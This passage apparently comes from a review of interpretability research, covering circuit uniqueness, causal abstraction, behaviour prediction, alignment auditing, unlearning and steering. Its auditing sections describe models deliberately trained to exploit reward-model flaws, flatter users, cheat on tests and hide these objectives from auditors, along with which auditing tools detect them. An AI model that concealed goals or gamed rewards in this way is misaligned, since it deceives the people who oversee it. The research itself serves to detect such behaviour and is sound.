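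Those 11 connections alone got over 90% of sentences right, which suggests a common core. Three of the 11 got 86.7% right by themselves. When Chen and colleagues banned these three, the search no longer found accurate circuits for the whole task, but it did find accurate ones for each order of the names separately. They conclude that the circuits are meaningful, but that none is *the* mechanism.

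The three-connection circuit shows why this evidence is weaker than it looks. It runs from the word vectors through the first MLP block to a single head, then to the output. The head appears to be a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. Without its usual inputs, it would attend to all the words equally, and so lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit produces the right answer through a mechanism largely unrelated to the full model's.

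The search rewarded circuits for getting the name right and set everything outside them to zero, so it could find parts of the model that *can* do the task but normally don't. Stricter criteria leave fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare circuits that only had to get the name right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for all words. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% under the looser criterion and 34% under the stricter one. The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

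### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. This should take the same computation whether the words are common or rare. The researchers sorted words into four frequency bands and added a control condition that drew words from all four in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, three per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and removes those that barely affect the output.

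In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in all but the smallest model, rarer words produced larger circuits. These differences could mean that the circuits specialise, but extraction was unreliable even within a single band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections found for only one band to those common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the added connections helped with words of any frequency. They also copied each model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied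 state at least 94% of the time.

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections common to all five recovered only 14% in the largest model, probably because ACDC keeps different routes in different conditions when several are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues used a similarly strict count when they found only 11 shared connections, so their result doesn't rule out a larger set of connections that most circuits share.

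To check that their procedure could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two real ones. They trained ten small transformers on prompts whose first token signals one of two rules, either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

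Many studies test circuits in a way that would hide these results. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, they leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact, including those outside the circuit. For the connections common to all five conditions, this looser test inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results, except that one of the five models did slightly better (by 1.9 points) on the band its circuit came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation, and relied mainly on ACDC. Their circuits also don't distinguish between positions in the text, so they could miss specialisation by position. The case with two mechanisms is artificial, and doesn't show that the procedure would detect competing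 mechanisms in ordinary language models. The results also don't establish whether the models have several independent routes or ACDC can just describe one route in several ways.

Other circuits may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it found through different but defensible analysis choices did not function alike. Differences in structure alone therefore can't settle the question.

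### When any algorithm fits

In algorithm-first searches, a step in the algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a representation into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back and let the network finish the run. The map is usually linear, for example a rotation, so each coordinate corresponds to a direction in the original representation.

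Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. They assume that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text
- different inputs always produce different representations at every layer
- some representation at each layer leads to each possible output
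- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the network's input from a representation, itself compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and supply a representation that makes the network produce the same output.

In practice, such maps can fit even networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses the order of the names to pick the answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Using non-linear maps, they fitted it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their most complex map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The fit of linear maps followed the model's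 performance much more closely.

Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the network represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled way to do so. Testing the map on new kinds of input also helps. When the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data, the map failed. Researchers can also check the map by fitting it to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang gave their probes random labels.

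However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also find spurious pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that in a minimal sense a network may implement every algorithm that some map can fit to it. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. One circuit checks each pair for a match, then compares the results. Another checks the first pair but computes the answer directly from all four objects. The intermediate values of each circuit can be calculated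 from those of the other, so a map can translate between them.

However, only the circuit that checks each pair helps predict how a system would handle a new kind of object, such as arrows in place of faces. The system would only need to recognise whether the two arrows match, and the rest of the computation would stay the same. Geiger and colleagues argue that a map unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. Such predictive power seems a better standard than fit alone, although it requires testing the explanation on inputs that were not used to find it.

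Researchers can partly test whether two models use equivalent algorithms without knowing what the algorithms are. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter parts of a model that don't affect the task, then check whether the altered model's representations are closer to the original's than to another model's. If the two models use equivalent algorithms, the altered model's representations shouldn't be consistently closer to either model's. On the task with Mary and John, the average similarity score (maximum 1) was at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

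Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This is convincing for prediction, as long as the rival explanations agree on the inputs of interest, but less convincing for repair. Someone who wanted to stop the four-unit network from computing XOR might delete "A or B" and "A and B" and find that the network still computes it.

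### What "the circuit" can still mean

Repeating the extraction can show which parts of a circuit are stable and which are accidents of the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, keeping only the connections that most of them share. It makes sense to vary the examples too, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially. But a search that is always biased towards the same route will find it every time. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits depend on the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads in a layer. Penalising overlap with earlier circuits, as they did, is a better way to look for alternatives.

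A circuit also isn't necessarily unique just because the behaviour fails without it. Removing only "A and B" from the four-unit network makes the network give the wrong answer when both inputs are 1, even though "A but not B" and "B but not A" can together compute XOR without the other two units.

A researcher who claims to have found "the circuit" can therefore usually show only that certain connections are enough to produce the behaviour on certain prompts when the other connections are disabled in a particular way. Claims about the kind of computation can be more robust than any list of connections. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were in the core shared by all five conditions. The evidence that this model copies words with induction heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one of the 15 circuits extracted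 from it.

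## Which methods help to predict a model's behaviour or uncover a hidden one?

An explanation can be useful without being unique if it helps people predict what a model will do. Researchers can easily check these predictions by running the model. In a test called counterfactual simulatability, someone reads an explanation of one output and then predicts how the model will respond to a different input. For example, a person who has learned that GPT-2 small favours the name that appears only once should predict "John" when the second "John" in the prompt becomes "Mary".

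Most people would predict "John" without any explanation, so researchers compare predictions made with and without a method's output and credit the method only with the improvement. In recent studies the predictor is usually a language model, because it can attempt the same task many times without remembering the answer.

A method can predict a model's behaviour well without describing its mechanism correctly. For example, knowing only one of the two circuits in the four-unit XOR network is enough to predict all its outputs. The main comparisons of data-centric and architecture-centric methods all score predictions or guesses about behaviour, so none tests whether a method described a mechanism correctly.

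### Recovering a planted rule

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour, so that they can check a method's output against it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 model organisms to make yes-or-no decisions using randomly chosen rules. In one scenario, a model reads ten fields describing a car, such as its year, price and colour, and recommends whether to buy it. Each rule used between one and four of the ten fields. A rule with two fields might accept new cars under $40,000 and used cars under $15,000.

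A third of the models learned to state their true rule after each answer, a third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third received no training in explanation. These differences matter because a tool that reads a model's internals might seem impressive when asking the model would have worked just as well.

Zhong and colleagues express this as a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be some examples of the model's decisions, V its explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on X. Adding W to the other information can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

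√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If a truthful explanation already determines the decision, I is 0 and no tool can help.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus one kind of extra information about those inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. The last column gives the F1 score for naming the right fields, as a percentage.

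| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanation training | Accuracy, truthful models | Accuracy, untruthful models | Right fields, no explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
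| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| None, but a vote among decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

For truthful models, the model's own explanation was the most useful. Without a truthful explanation, gradients and RelP, which replaces ordinary gradients with relevance propagation, improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing never improved it by more than half a point. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, but the ranking was stable when Zhong and colleagues varied the number of examples from 3 to 50. With three examples, RelP's lead over the baseline grew to about 10 points.

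The last row of the table makes the gains in accuracy look less impressive. A program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples did about as well as plain gradients, without using the model's internals. Although the program had the advantage of being built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, its success suggests that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the examples. But the gradient methods were better than this program at naming the right fields, so they seem to provide information that is hard to get from the examples.

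Knowing the fields isn't enough to recover a complicated rule. A rule with four fields can contain 15 separate tests, and ten examples can't determine all the thresholds. For these rules, RelP improved the score for naming fields by 22.7 points but improved accuracy by only 3.6 points, to 60.8%.

### Why gradients helped

To explain the difference between the tools, Zhong and colleagues converted the tools' outputs into a score for each field and examined what made the scores vary. They used 80 of the car models and the five fields with only two possible values. A score might depend on which field is scored, its value, or whether the model's rule uses it. The table shows how much of the variation each factor explains, with each column adding to the one before.

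| Method | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, raw activity | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens might, for example, score colour above condition in every model, whether or not the rule uses colour. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients reflect the model's decision, while the logit lens mostly reflects how the model represents the text. Probes have a similar problem, since they can detect properties the model doesn't use.

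The analysis is plausible as an explanation, but it depends on how the researchers turned each output into a single number. For SAEs, they added up the activity of features whose descriptions mention the field. This would miss a feature for "expensive" if its description didn't mention price. The SAEs also came from a public collection made for Gemma 2, the model that Zhong and colleagues started from, so the SAEs may have lacked features for rules that the models learned later.

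Pando also suits feature attribution, because every rule is a function of labelled parts of the input and a gradient measures how the decision responds to each part. The test doesn't cover how the model combines price with condition, which circuit tracing is meant to explain. It also leaves out rules based on unlabelled properties, such as the tone of a request. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on such properties, but they find it worrying that most tools failed even in this simple setting.

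Better use of the existing tools improved accuracy only slightly. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the procedure. It tested 78 variants, including some with SAE features and attention weights. The best was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP and still relied on RelP's scores.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each real user prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour in the answers. An agent then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

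In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by the parameter "max", rounds down and adds the parameter "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had apparently misled Gemma about what the code does.

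Each experiment provides a claim that another model can judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". There were 1,294 such claims for Gemma. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads Gemma's internal activity. The tools were SAEs, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen token in ordinary text.

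None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by how often a true claim got a higher probability than a false one. Across different limits on tool use, the score changed by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was statistically significant. They got the same result with a second target model, with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

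The tools changed individual predictions, but the improvements and new errors cancelled out. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time. For example, a description of Gemma's activity might mention maximums and ranges without indicating that the parameter names caused the mistake.

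This is strong evidence about these three tools, but the test excludes some of the best architecture-centric methods. The task is to predict what happens when the input is edited. A predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment itself, and one that could patch or steer the model's activity could approximate it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore allowed only tools that read activity. They didn't test gradients, so their results don't conflict with Pando's. They also don't know the best achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

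Language models can sometimes suggest the cause of a strange behaviour from a description alone, which may weaken the common defence that interpretability tools suggest hypotheses people would not otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that judging between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them. But four cases are too few to settle the matter, and whoever writes such a description already knows the cause, which may influence the wording.

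Training on the results of past edits worked much better than reading activity. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On new cases, both improved considerably and came close to Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on special access to their own internals, because in a separate comparison, a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did after the same training.

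### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing is harder because the auditor doesn't know which behaviour to explain. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it was doing so. Its training data included invented documents describing 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending films. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

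Searching the training data helped partly because the documents openly described the flaws. A team that noticed odd film recommendations could look for texts that explained them. Searching would help much less if the texts gave no hint of the behaviour, as in subliminal learning.

Teams also found the objective by examining SAE features, but this was not independent of the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in that audit had been trained on the invented documents. Unusual prompts also revealed information about the flaws. Such information appeared in 1.2% of samples when Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about the assistant.

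The result suggests that access beyond ordinary queries helps, but comparing four teams can't show which kind of access mattered most, because the teams also differed in skill. Nor can anyone repeat the audit after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) addresses this by replacing the teams with AI agents. A single agent solved the same audit 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

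Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to the agents' success. One agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. The success rates may be inflated because Anthropic also used this audit while developing the agents.

Later work suggests that an auditor may not need the training data. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that agents with natural-language autoencoders found the root cause of the same model's behaviour more often than baseline agents. The agents with autoencoders could succeed even though neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the documents used to train the behaviour into the model.

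Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to hide its objective, the two unusual kinds of prompt revealed almost nothing. But an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents contained a feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. The feature was also active on the documents describing these flaws. The researchers did not run an audit with it, and an auditor might not have recognised its significance, because it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original model.

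### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

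This second stage of training was needed because many models would otherwise have revealed their behaviour. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and most set-ups gave it one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and ran each 16 times on every model. The table shows some of the results.

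| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatically written prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
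| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and in each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with models trained on documents and then trained not to confess, using the milder of two methods. For these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and then with the milder method, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points for models trained with the stronger method.

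These tools did sometimes reveal a behaviour that ordinary chat usually missed. The auditor discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, compared with 8 using SAE features and 14 using activation oracles. But two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

The best black-box tools may work partly by making the model reproduce its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the auditor had it write user messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour's target. None of the internal tools helped here. Text completion was also especially effective on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%. Recovering training data this way would help anyone without access to the training set, but the advantage might be smaller for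 behaviour that didn't come from a concentrated set of similar texts.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For a model that cheats on programming tests, one SAE feature was about the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This pointed towards the behaviour, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The gap also occurs with tools that don't examine the model's internals. Petri's summaries clearly described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

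The auditor also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the investigations where text completion was available without automatically written prompts, the auditor never tried it. Other tools gave it false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then investigated those instead of the real ones.

The comparison therefore measures how well one auditor used a particular form of each tool, not how much information the tool provides. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to be fair to the internal tools by filtering out noisy results and testing different designs on some of the models. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger auditor might learn more from SAE features, but it might also write better prompts, so the ranking might not change.

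### How planting the behaviour affects the results

How easy a behaviour is to find can depend on how it was trained into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small OLMo and Gemma models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that most versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool could find a quirk were therefore unlikely to come from its strength alone.

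In their most realistic training method, Szablewski and colleagues repeated one stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into the data. This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Activation oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% on average for all the training methods. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that learned a quirk by imitating another model that had it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace, which the imitating models don't inherit.

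Adding unrelated data to the training set, a common way to make model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect on how hard the quirk was to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about the same in four. The tools generally worked better when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was added, but an auditor of a new frontier model may not have a suitable earlier version.

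This probably explains some of the difference between CHIVE and the earlier audits. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. An auditor couldn't use that strategy to explain Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because the misleading names were in the prompt.

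In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. Pando's car models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original model's. They retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which preserved more of the original abilities, and retested nine of Pando's set-ups. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Damage from training may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando, but this correlation doesn't show that it would beat the baseline on undamaged models.

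They also found that a single run of Pando's procedure can be very unreliable. When they applied RelP five times to one model with a three-field rule, GPT-5.1 proposed a different rule almost every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over hundreds of models are much more reliable than its result for any one of them.

But a more natural model isn't always easier to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained 163 models to make medical decisions biased by a patient's race, gender or age. Among the models with a racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias in both their written reasoning and their internal activity. Among those with a gender bias, the models that kept more conversational ability revealed less in their internal activity.

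Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways, with the behaviour equally strong in all of them. AuditBench uses a wider range of training methods than Pando, which used only one basic method, but it doesn't match the strength of the behaviour across its models. A tool's success rate on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find a behaviour nobody planted.

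## Does knowing the cause help to change the behaviour?

The obvious way to remove an unwanted behaviour is to find the component responsible and change it. This plan relies on three separate claims: that the component produces the behaviour in normal use, that changing the component changes the behaviour, and that there is no better place to intervene.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome" because layer 5 adds 4 to the difference between their scores, while the other layers add nothing. Editing layer 9 to subtract 10 from that difference changes the answer to "Rome", although layer 9 played no part in the original answer. Layer 9 might be the better place to edit if layer 5 also supplies many other facts that an edit there would damage.

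### Editing facts where the model stores them

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which researchers corrupt a run by adding noise to the words that name a subject. Meng and colleagues (2022) used it to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts that editing that layer will work. They traced 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME at various layers to insert false answers.

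Tracing results barely predicted editing success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods, and with other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It was most informative when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, the situation tracing itself creates.

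"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, as in the Paris and Rome example. It also argues that tracing measures where a model carries information during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change would work best. Tracing could therefore correctly locate a fact in GPT-J and still be a poor guide to editing that fact. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

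### Edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. An earlier method was to train a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, select the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shift their outputs towards their average for true answers. This made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so truthfulness seemed to be located in the selected heads.

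Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with an edit trained on pairs of true and false answers. With this stronger edit, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them were each enough on their own, although probes on those heads were not especially accurate.

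Wang and Veitch conclude that the success of a local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. This is convincing for edits that researchers train to produce the behaviour, because such training can write something new into almost any head. But it doesn't show that the selected heads are irrelevant in normal use. The simple shift did work better on the selected heads than on random ones, though Wang and Veitch point out that the same activity determined both which heads to select and how to shift them, so the comparison may have been unfair to the random heads.

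### Suppressing knowledge or removing it

Location may matter more for unlearning, which tries to remove some knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that common unlearning methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removes the knowledge.

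In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing where to edit a model. Output tracing finds components with a large effect on the answer. The other method finds the MLP layers that look up a fact, by checking where probes for the fact rapidly become more accurate. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model associated with certain athletes, then retrained the models on the true sports of half of those athletes. For the other half, retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions.

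Guo and colleagues think that output tracing mainly finds components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact in place for other components to use. Probes supported this, since they could still recover a player's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after such edits. However, the choice of which components to edit made little difference when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once.

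Two later studies planted facts in known places, so that errors in locating them could not affect the result. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained facts about invented authors into a random 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks can add to the residual stream. They then applied unlearning either to those vectors or to a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, targeting the vectors that held the facts did not significantly improve the trade-off between forgetting these facts and remembering others. With one method on a Llama model, the average score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others.

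Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got a more encouraging result. They planted invented people's personal details in random sets of individual weights. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, three existing unlearning methods were almost as likely to change the wrong weights as the right ones, even when the model's answers suggested it had forgotten. A simple method that could change only the right weights worked at least as well. It also best resisted attempts to recover the forgotten addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details and prompting them repeatedly, but for phone and driver's licence numbers one existing method was equally resistant.

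These findings are compatible, because Lee and colleagues mainly measured performance straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the knowledge back. Changes to many different parts of a model can probably stop it giving an answer, but whether the loss lasts probably depends more on which weights are changed. LACUNA doesn't establish this, because its successful method also used a different training objective from existing methods, and the main comparison didn't include the same method applied to random weights. An experiment that included random weights and then tried to recover the knowledge would be much more informative. Ordinary training also may not confine a fact to a small set of weights, as these experiments did.

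### Steering a model through its representations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The simplest version adds a vector w, scaled by a strength α, to the representation h at some layer, giving h + αw. A common choice of w is the average representation of texts that contain a concept minus the average for texts that don't.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts to compare ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 gives 0. The paper also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in a text.

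| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to representations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
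| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best and required no knowledge of its internals. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting the concept but among the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept may have little effect on the output. With every steering method, the model followed the original instruction less well as the strength increased.

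Part of the poor result for SAEs came from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that the SAE features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from those that promote it in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and got scores close to LoRA's but below prompting's. They kept only the best matches between features and tags, and prompting also improved with their simpler labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which is useful for checking what an SAE feature does but less useful in a product.

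Prompting no longer leads across the whole benchmark. The trained steering method in Wu, Yu and colleagues' *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) substantially narrowed the gap, and when used to suppress a concept, it withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompting. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which imitates a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity, beat both prompting and LoRA on two of the benchmark's four settings. This is good evidence that steering can work well, but weaker evidence that it works because we understand the model's components, since the method learns what to do from prompts.

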